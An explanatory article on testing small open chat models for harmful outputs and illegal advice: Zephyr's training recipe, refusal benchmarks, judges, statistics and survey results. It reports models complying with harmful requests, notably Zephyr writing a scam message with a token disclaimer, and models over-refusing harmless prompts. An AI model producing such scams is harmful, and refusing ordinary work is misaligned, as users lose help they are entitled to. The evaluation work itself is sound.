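# Safety testing of small open chat models after alignment fine-tuning: harmful outputs and requests for illegal advice

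## What is an intent-aligned chat model, and what does its usual evaluation leave out?

A small open chat model is a conversational language model that anyone can download and run, with roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training). Developers usually publish such a model with benchmark scores that measure how well it follows instructions and how much it knows. Safety testing checks whether the model helps when a user plainly requests something harmful or illegal. A model can do very well on the benchmarks without anyone having checked this.

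Zephyr-7B is a useful case. A team at Hugging Face, which runs the main download site for open models, released it in 2023. The team published the data, code and training recipe, and stated in writing that it had not considered safety. Zephyr is weak by 2026 standards, but its recipe is simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

### From a base model to Zephyr

Every chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may continue with another question, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned Mistral AI's base model, Mistral 7B, into an assistant called Zephyr through two rounds of further training. Their goal was intent alignment, which means training a model to do what its user wants. That goal doesn't include refusing requests, so a model that writes a convincing scam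 message when a user wants one is still following the user's intent.

Both rounds used distillation, which means training a small model on answers or ratings from a stronger one. This was cheap because the team needed no human annotators and a training run typically took two to four hours on 16 data-centre graphics processors.

The first round was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The examples came from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated. A first attempt on the whole collection produced a model that made capitalisation mistakes and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team therefore corrected the capitals and filtered the dialogues for helpfulness, which left about 200,000 (the clean-up also took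 out some of the caution that the teacher model had shown). The training objective is short:

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{C}}\ \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the teacher's answer to it, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of such pairs. The model is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after request $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the collection, and $\arg\max$ picks the model for which that average is highest. Training therefore makes the teacher's answers as probable as possible. This training teaches the model to politely refuse harmful requests only if the collection contains such refusals.

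### What the second round rewards

The second round was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the team used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one.

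Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised the method as a shortcut. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, and then trains the chat model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known mathematical fact about that second step. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the best possible model $\pi_r$ has an exact form:

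$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting point, which for Zephyr is the model after SFT. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises drift away from it, and $Z(x)$ is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

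$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

(The Zephyr paper omits the first logarithm from this line, evidently by mistake, since it appears in the training objective that follows.) An answer's reward is therefore higher the more the trained model raises its probability relative to the reference model.

The next step needs a link between rewards and preferences. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the request alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This is a great convenience, because $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

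$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of rated pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer is under the model in training than under the reference model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability. The formula has no separate reward model or explicit penalty for drift. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the reference model in the formula penalizes drift implicitly.

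At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, which makes the loss about 0.69. If the preferred answer then becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, Zephyr's setting of $\beta = 0.1$ raises the probability in the formula only to about 0.53 and lowers the loss to about 0.63, so further training can still lower the loss considerably. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence on each update.

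The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable. This happened with Zephyr, according to the training log Hugging Face published in the model card (the information page that accompanies the download). On rated pairs held back from training, the final average reward was −4.52 for preferred answers and −8.32 for rejected ones. The negative rewards mean that both kinds of answer had, on average, become less probable than they were before DPO. The trained model ranked the preferred answer higher in 78% of these pairs.

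In this formula, "preferred" means whatever the rater preferred, with no separate requirement that the response be safe. DPO will teach the model to refuse harmful requests if the prompts include such requests and the rater scores refusals higher. It will teach helpfulness and instruction-following if the ratings reward those.

### What the benchmarks measure

Zephyr's developers reported results on two chat benchmarks and one leaderboard of knowledge and reasoning tests.

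*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which each sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average. The criteria listed in the standard judging instructions are "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", which do not include harm.

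This kind of marking is useful. When Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of answers with those of human experts, the two agreed 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. MT-Bench also measures how well a model talks to a user, which knowledge tests miss. Fine-tuning the base model LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 good conversations taught it this skill but few new facts. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

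AlpacaEval consists of 805 single-turn instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score, called the win rate, is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. When Zephyr appeared, the judge was GPT-4 and the baseline was OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. The instructions come from several public datasets and may include a few awkward requests, but the judge only chooses the better of two answers and does not assess whether the model should have answered at all.

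The judge also tends to score longer answers higher. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a later version of the benchmark in which a GPT-4 model was the baseline. By definition, that model scores 50% against itself. Its score fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. They built a corrected win rate that estimates the result for answers of equal length. Refusals tend to be short, so the uncorrected score probably gave developers a slight reason to avoid them, although Dubois and colleagues did not test this.

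The third source of scores, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, included four multiple-choice tests that the Zephyr team used. ARC contains school science questions, HellaSwag has the model pick a sensible continuation of a short scene, and MMLU covers academic and professional subjects. TruthfulQA is the closest to a safety test, but it only checks whether the model picks answers that reflect common misconceptions. In all four, the model chooses among given options, so none of them tests whether it would refuse a request.

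These are the results that Tunstall and colleagues reported for Zephyr and for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model from Meta with ten times as many parameters and a great deal of human feedback behind it:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Llama 2 Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.34 | 6.86 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 90.60 | 92.66 |
| ARC (%) | 62.03 | 67.32 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 84.52 | 87.33 |
| MMLU (%) | 61.44 | 69.83 |
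| TruthfulQA (%) | 57.44 | 44.92 |

The main result, in the first row, was that a model that takes a few hours to fine-tune scored higher than one ten times its size. Both training rounds contributed. With one pass of each, SFT alone reached 6.64 on MT-Bench, DPO alone reached 4.76, and the two together reached 7.00. Two further passes of DPO raised the score to 7.34. The main limitation Tunstall and colleagues name is that GPT-4 both rated the answers in the training data and scored the models on the benchmark, and it is known to favour models distilled from it.

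A fairer examiner would still have left safety untested. A version of Zephyr that refuses every harmful request and one that fulfils them all could get identical scores in every row of the table.

Zheng and colleagues wrote that their paper on chat benchmarks "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety", and they expected that others could measure harmlessness by changing the judge's instructions. AlpacaEval's maintainers state on its website that it does not evaluate the safety of any model. In its documentation, they also warn against using the benchmark to decide whether a model is ready for release. They write that a small gap between ChatGPT and the best open models does not mean that the open models are ready to deploy.

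From June 2024 the Open LLM Leaderboard used six harder tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and expert knowledge, but none of them measures refusal. Hugging Face archived the project after evaluating more than 11,000 models. Research on the training methods has a similar gap. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) observe that studies of DPO and its rivals usually examine one technique or one quality at a time, and they propose a joint evaluation that includes safety.

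### The caveat, and the two aims behind it

In the introduction to the Zephyr paper, Tunstall and colleagues write that they were "primarily concerned with intent alignment of models for helpfulness" and did not consider whether the models "produce harmful outputs or provide illegal advice". They left this to future work, saying that suitable training data would be harder to produce. The model card includes a similar warning that Zephyr was not trained on human preferences about safety and can produce problematic text, especially when asked to.

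The caveat cites *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic that treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate aims and collects separate data for each. For helpfulness, paid workers gave the model ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language, and chose the more harmful answer. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

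Bai and colleagues then trained preference models, which predict the better of two answers, on different mixtures of the helpfulness and harmlessness data. A model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. If the two aims were merely unrelated, a model trained on helpfulness would have been right about half the time on harmlessness. Instead, it systematically chose the wrong answer, because when somebody wants help with a robbery, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one.

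A single model can still be trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data learned both aims, and larger ones handled the conflict between them better than smaller ones. Chat models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers, while those trained for both were much less harmful and still very helpful. For its next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic deliberately started with purely helpful models and aimed to make them harmless afterwards. Zephyr's recipe resembles the first stage of that process but has no later stage to make the model harmless.

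Harmlessness alone isn't enough either, because a model can achieve it by refusing every request. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues had models that recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which they attributed to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. An evaluation should therefore report on both, but Zephyr's reported only on helpfulness.

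### Harmful output and illegal advice

The caveat leaves two terms undefined. A harmful output is an answer that hurts somebody directly, such as abuse aimed at a person, or that gives the user practical help in hurting others. In a mild example from the Zephyr paper's appendix, Tunstall and colleagues told the model to write a scam text message, and it did so both before and after DPO. The post-DPO version offered a fake prize in exchange for bank details, then added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes only, but a scammer would just delete the disclaimer. The appendix includes only a couple of such prompts, so it shows that Zephyr could comply but not how often it would.

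Illegal advice is help with breaking the law, such as an explanation of how to hide cash income from the tax office. Harmful outputs and illegal advice overlap, since a scam message is also help with fraud. But a cruel message to a former friend may be lawful, and tips on fishing without a licence are illegal advice that does little damage. The law also varies by country, so the same answer can be illegal advice in one place and ordinary information in another.

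Illegal advice is easy to confuse with unqualified legal advice, which is an unreliable answer to a lawful question. For example, a tenant might ask whether the landlord can keep the deposit, and the model might confidently misstate the law. This can do harm, but the tenant still deserves an answer, so the model should answer accurately, acknowledge its limits and perhaps suggest seeing a lawyer. If a user asks for help evading tax, the model should decline.

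Bai and colleagues separated these cases in their instructions to workers. The assistant should politely refuse to help with anything highly inappropriate and never condone obviously illegal behaviour, but on important or sensitive questions it should be humble and encourage the user to seek expert advice. Automated judging can blur this distinction. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes instructions for a judge model to consider whether an answer aids "a dangerous or illegal act" and whether it gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". The judge must reply with a single yes or no, so a model that explains tax evasion and one that is merely overconfident about rental deposits would both count as harmful.

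## How are harmful requests and requests for illegal advice tested?

Testing a small chat model for harmful answers requires a list of harmful requests, a way to run the model as its users would, and a judge to label the answers. The tester then repeats the run with harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Each step involves a choice that can change the result by several percentage points, and sometimes by much more.

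### Choosing the prompts

Testers rarely have to write new requests because many sets already exist, but the choice of set matters, especially for illegal advice. In *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project that runs five public safety benchmarks on many models, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks since 2018. Only 12 of them had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight of the benchmarks across 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and report that many overlap.

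*SORRY-Bench* (2024) tests models with 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. To create the categories, Xie, Qi and colleagues merged those of ten earlier datasets and split vague ones such as "illegal activities" into specific ones. Four of them then reviewed whatever still fitted no category, until all four agreed that the list was complete. Having ten requests in every category corrects an imbalance in the older datasets, which had over three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm.

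The categories fall into four domains: hate speech, assistance with crimes or torts, potentially inappropriate topics, and potentially unqualified advice. Torts are civil wrongs for which a victim can sue, such as defamation. A request for help hiding income from the tax office belongs under crimes or torts, and a tenant's question about a deposit under unqualified advice.

The overall score includes five categories of unqualified advice, which make up 50 of the 440 prompts. A model that answered all 50 and refused everything else would have an overall compliance rate of 11% without helping with any crime. This case is plausible, because most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested do answer legal questions. A tester who wants to measure illegal advice should therefore report the crimes-or-torts domain separately. Xie and colleagues designed the categories for this kind of selective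 use, since some developers want their models to give legal advice and others think it too risky.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is larger but has coarser categories. It lists 510 harmful behaviours, including 110 that involve an image. The other 400 are text only: 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 100 requests that come with background information. The 200 standard requests are best suited to a plain test of a chat model. "Illegal activities" is one of seven categories, alongside others such as cybercrime and harassment, but there is no category for unqualified advice.

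Mazeika and colleagues based HarmBench's requests on the usage policies of four AI companies and left out those that many people have good reasons to make. For example, developers of security software and criminals who want to lock up other people's files both write encryption functions, so testers would learn little from a refusal to write one. To check how easy the requested material was to find, one author spent ten minutes per set searching Google for 20 requests from each of two older datasets and from HarmBench's requests with background information. The searches found answers to 55% and 50% of the requests from the older datasets and to none of the HarmBench ones. If a search engine would have given the same answer, a model's compliance still shows that it will answer harmful requests, but it doesn't add much danger.

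A HarmBench score can measure how a model responds to either disguised or plain harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues built the set mainly to test disguised requests, with plain ones as a baseline. HELM Safety gives the model each of the 400 text behaviours directly and grades the answers with its own classifier, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. Only the direct version is relevant to how a model treats an ordinary user who makes a harmful request.

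BeaverTails-Eval has 700 harmful prompts in 14 categories. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) combined it with SORRY-Bench, the harmful half of XSTest (described below) and 500 more prompts from the wider BeaverTails collection, for a total of 1,840. They used GPT-4o to sort a large pool of requests into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, and sampled the 500 from the harmful group. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's decisions by hand and agreed with 78, though even a careful reader can't always tell a user's intent from one line.

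AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, it contains about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, divided into a practice set and an official set. The categories include non-violent crime and specialised advice, including legal advice. AILuminate grades models relative to a reference group of open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which makes it unusually relevant to small models. But a good grade means only that a model is about as safe as the reference group or safer. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states this limit, and adds that the prompts are artificial and that the test does not cover longer conversations.

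Testers can use real requests instead of artificial ones. For an agent safety ranking in December 2026, the evaluation company Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, according to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Such prompts show what people actually ask for, but only on that platform.

For the harmless half of the test, XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A typical safe prompt would be a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, which a model should answer. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) has 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, including around 1,000 that are hard even for leading models. It also includes 600 toxic prompts so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

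| Prompt set | Size | Categories | Where illegal advice appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful | 44 | Under crimes or torts, apart from unqualified advice |
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 harmful | 14 | Spread over several kinds of crime |
| HarmBench | 400 text (200 of them standard requests), 110 with images | 7 | Under illegal activities, cybercrime, and weapons and drugs |
| AILuminate | About 24,000 | 12 | Under several kinds of crime, apart from specialised advice |
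| XSTest | 200 harmful, 250 harmless | 10 types of harmless prompt | No separate category |

The phrasing of a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. Xie and colleagues wrote all 440 base prompts as instructions ("write", "explain"). When they reworded the prompts as questions, six of eight models refused slightly more often, and the compliance rate of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell by 13 percentage points. A tester who compares two models should therefore use the same wording for both.

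### Running the model

Chat models are trained on text with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. The official chat template, which developers normally publish with the weights, adds these markers. If a tester omits the template, the model receives text in a format that its safety training never covered. Xie and colleagues found that omitting it raised compliance with harmful requests by 7 to 30 percentage points in Llama 2 and Gemma models but left it about the same in Llama 3 models. A tester who makes this mistake could report a serious safety problem that ordinary users would never encounter.

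The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, can also change the answers. Xie and colleagues mostly left it out. A developer who ships a model with a system prompt might test the model both with and without it, because people who download the weights can remove the prompt.

Testers also have to choose a temperature, a number that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). At zero the model always picks the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same prompt should give the same answer every time. At higher settings the answers vary. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0. They ran SORRY-Bench's prompts on versions of two small models at both 0 and 0.7. The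 higher temperature always gave a higher average rate of harmful answers for the model with 1 billion parameters, but made no visible difference for the one with 7 billion. Greedy decoding is easier to reproduce, but 0.7 is closer to how people use chat models, so it makes sense to report results for both.

The tester also has to set a maximum answer length. If the answer stops after a few dozen tokens, the judge may see a polite opening but miss the refusal or the requested help that follows. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length limit alone could shift the measured success rate by up to 30% when a simple text-matching rule did the judging, and they settled on 512 tokens as a standard. The tester can then generate the answers and save them in full so that others can judge them again later.

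### Judging the answers

Testers check every other judge against human judgements. For SORRY-Bench, six of its authors labelled 7,040 answers from various models as either fulfilment or refusal. An answer counted as fulfilment if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the request. Apologies and warnings made no difference, so Zephyr's scam message would count as fulfilment despite its disclaimer about educational purposes. An answer that began with "Sure, here is my response" but then offered nothing useful counted as a refusal.

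Mazeika and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting any clear attempt as compliance, even a malicious program full of errors. This matters a lot for small models, which often make mistakes. A model that gives a criminal faulty help has no working safeguard, and the next version may be more competent. But a tester measuring how much damage a model could do today would want to know that the program doesn't run.

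Human labelling is slow, so most testers automate it. The crudest automatic judge is a refusal classifier that searches for set phrases such as "I'm sorry, I cannot". Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a dataset labelled this way, with the raw answers kept so others can regrade them. Phrase matching takes almost no compute, but it counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. A better refusal classifier is a small language model trained on human labels.

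To compare judges, Xie and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and humans agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The correction is necessary because 69.6% of the human labels were refusals, so a judge that labeled every answer a refusal would agree with the humans 69.6% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

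Phrase matching reached a kappa of 0.37. GPT-4o, given only written instructions, reached 0.79 and took about 260 seconds to judge the whole benchmark. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,640 human labels, and it reached 0.81 in about 11 seconds. They chose this model as SORRY-Bench's official judge, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor can use it for free.

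Harm classifiers assess whether an answer is safe, rather than whether the model refused. Llama Guard, a family of models from Meta, uses both the request and the answer to label the answer safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. Version 3 uses the list that MLCommons developed. If a user asks for an insult and the model writes one too mild to offend anyone, a refusal classifier should label the answer as fulfilment, while a harm classifier should label it as safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both kinds of classifier because many researchers no longer regard refusal as the only safe answer. A model may also respond safely by explaining why a plan is dangerous and pointing to useful help, without giving details that somebody could misuse.

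The most flexible judge is a general language model with written instructions. It can apply a separate marking scheme to each prompt, as in *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on threats to national security and public safety. However, companies update their models without warning, so a score from last year may be impossible to reproduce. Small prompted judges can also refuse to judge. When Xie and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reason step by step before judging, it often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to answer. They counted those refusals as disagreement, and the model's kappa fell to −0.51.

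It helps to try any judge on awkward cases before using it. Mazeika and colleagues used three kinds: answers that start with a refusal and then help anyway, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many classifiers from earlier studies failed on these cases. It also helps to label a sample of the tested model's own answers by hand, because a judge that works well on one model can do badly on another.

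### From labels to rates

Suppose there are $N$ harmful prompts and $M$ harmless ones. For harmful prompt $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the model fulfilled the request and 0 if it refused, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the judge found the answer harmful and 0 if not. For harmless prompt $j$, let $r_j$ be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered. The three rates are then simple averages:

$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

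$$\text{harmful-answer rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j$$

Many papers call either of the first two measures an attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack. Mazeika and colleagues define their attack success rate as the share of test prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour. When the test uses a single plain request for each behaviour, this rate equals the compliance rate.

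The harmful-answer rate is usually lower than the share of requests the model fulfils, since a model can fulfil a request harmlessly. But it could be higher, because a model can also give a harmful answer while refusing, for example by declining to write a threatening letter and then suggesting something worse.

To measure the false refusal rate, testers have to decide separately how to count responses that answer only half of a question, or answer it fully after a lecture. The original XSTest evaluation used a four-level scale, with labels from two human annotators and a GPT-4 judge, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page. A tester who wants a single rate has to specify which of those levels count as refusal.

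In an example with invented numbers, a developer runs a small model on 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble them. The judges find that the model fulfilled 60 of the harmful requests, gave harmful answers to 44 of them, and refused 20 of the harmless ones.

| Rate | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 36% |
| Harmful answers | 44 of 200 | 22% | 16% to 28% |
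| False refusals | 20 of 250 | 8% | 5% to 11% |

The intervals allow for the fact that another 200 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different count. For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $N$ prompts, the usual approximation is:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

This gives a harmful-answer rate of 0.22 ± 0.057. If another model scored 0.25 on the same number of prompts, the developer would have no good reason to call either model safer.

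### How many prompts are enough?

The approximation breaks down when the count is zero. Imagine that a model gives no harmful answers to 70 prompts. The formula returns an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 70 prompts had proved that the model will never give a harmful answer. A better approach is to find the highest true rate $p$ at which 70 clean answers in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{70} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/70} \approx 0.042$$

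So the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 4%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick estimate of this limit, which is 4.3% here. A 4% rate would be substantial for a model with thousands of users.

Each SORRY-Bench category has only ten prompts, so a single category is weak evidence about one model. By the same calculation, ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true compliance rate of up to 26%. The categories are useful for spotting a large weakness or finding patterns across many models, but a developer can't conclude from ten refusals under fraud that the model won't help with fraud.

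Comparing two checkpoints, for instance before and after a round of training, takes more prompts than many people expect. Let $p_1$ be the rate before and $p_2$ the rate after. The number of prompts needed for each checkpoint is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 provides 80% power, so the test would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 prompts per checkpoint. The harmful half of XSTest is just about large enough. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700 prompts per checkpoint, which is more than SORRY-Bench contains and about the size of BeaverTails-Eval. If both checkpoints get the same prompts, comparing their results prompt by prompt usually takes fewer, because the easy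 and hard prompts are the same for both.

Running 100 prompts five times each gives less information than running 500 prompts once, because runs of the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes. Arena ran every request five times, and the most compliant of its 15 models complied in 44.2% of runs. If the runs had been independent, each with that probability of compliance, the model would have complied at least once for about 95% of the requests. It did so for 68.3%, 凤凰网科技 reported, so its compliance depended a good deal on the request. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how often a persistent user would eventually get help, which here was for about two thirds of the requests.

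These intervals also leave out mistakes by the judge and differences between training runs. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small model on the same data several times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training). In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled after four passes through the data ranged from 73% to 82%. All of those models faced the same 440 prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap, which is about as wide as the whole 95% interval for one model tested on that many prompts. A claim about a training recipe, as opposed to one particular model, therefore needs several training runs.

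### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models on speed, price and ability, added a safety ranking called the Safety Index. The index combines five evaluations, according to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026). Four are adapted from public benchmarks: FORTRESS, OR-Bench, CyberSecEval (on cyberattacks) and Iris Safety. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether models still refuse requests disguised in common ways. The index therefore covers both direct and disguised requests, and a poor score may come partly from the disguised ones.

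The final score is a refusal-weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the rate at which the model answers harmless ones. In its simplest form, such a mean looks like this:

$$S = wR + (1-w)A, \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $R$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $A$ is the share of harmless requests answered, and $w$ is the weight given to refusal. With an invented weight of 0.7, a cautious model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 87.5%. A permissive model that refuses 80% and answers 98% would score 85.4%. Their scores are close, but the permissive model complies with four times as many harmful requests, so anyone choosing between them should look at the two rates separately.

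*FORTRESS* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart and reports separate scores for risk and excessive refusal, both out of 100. The separate scores show that models can fail in opposite ways, which a single score would hide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14 and an over-refusal score of 22, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost zero for over-refusal.

Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without added safety filters, since a person with bad intentions could do the same. It tests proprietary models through their makers' services, where such filters may be active. A gap between an open model and a proprietary one may therefore come from the filters as much as from the training. The method works well for comparing small open models with each other, because all of them are tested without added filters.

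At launch the index covered 56 models, with a separate chart for those with open weights. Developers of a small model can run the four public benchmarks themselves, even if it isn't on that chart. The results wouldn't be strictly comparable with the published ranking, but they would show whether the model refuses any of the test requests.

The index's coverage is a bigger limitation for illegal advice. The company and its partners deliberately began with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The examples they list for this first version are offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Fraud, theft and tax evasion are not among them. The index may still include some fraud through FORTRESS, since one of that benchmark's three domains covers criminal and financial offences, according to Scale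 Labs, the research arm of the company that published it.

Starting with requests that everyone considers unacceptable means that nobody can dismiss a bad score as a difference in values. It also spares the tester hard cases, such as a fraudulent letter that looks much like an ordinary sales letter, but models are more likely to comply with those. In Arena's test, models acting as agents with tools complied in 18.9% of the runs involving scams and 11.6% of those involving cyberattacks. These figures may not carry over to small chat models, but they suggest that a test without everyday crime will tend to make models look safer than they are. Fraud is one of HELM Safety's six risk categories, and SORRY-Bench has ten fraud prompts under crimes and torts. A developer who cares about illegal advice should run one of these benchmarks as well.

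## How often do small open models answer harmful requests?

The rate depends heavily on the model. Some small open models give harmful answers to about one in ten plainly worded harmful requests, and others to three in four. The rate also depends on the test. Two research groups measured the same 13 models and got average rates of 13% and 30%.

### A survey of 59 models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 chat models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They list the models' release dates as April 2023 to April 2025. Most of the survey concerns adversarial prompts, but the team also asked every model each question directly. The table below uses only those direct requests.

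The test set has 70 questions, five in each of 14 categories that follow AI companies' usage policies. Wang and colleagues used each model's default chat template, switched off random sampling and limited answers to 512 tokens. They classified the answers with the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to label answers as safe or unsafe. Its labels match human labels about 93% of the time.

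They ran each experiment five times, but with sampling off this adds little information about direct requests, and every published direct-request rate is indeed a whole number of seventieths. The intervals in this table therefore treat each result as 70 answers:

| Model | Harmful answers (of 70) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | 12.9% | 5% to 21% |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 | 14.3% | 6% to 22% |
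| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 21.4% | 12% to 31% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 31 | 44.3% | 33% to 56% |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 50 | 71.4% | 61% to 82% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat | 53 | 75.7% | 66% to 86% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat (for comparison) | 13 | 18.6% | 9% to 28% |

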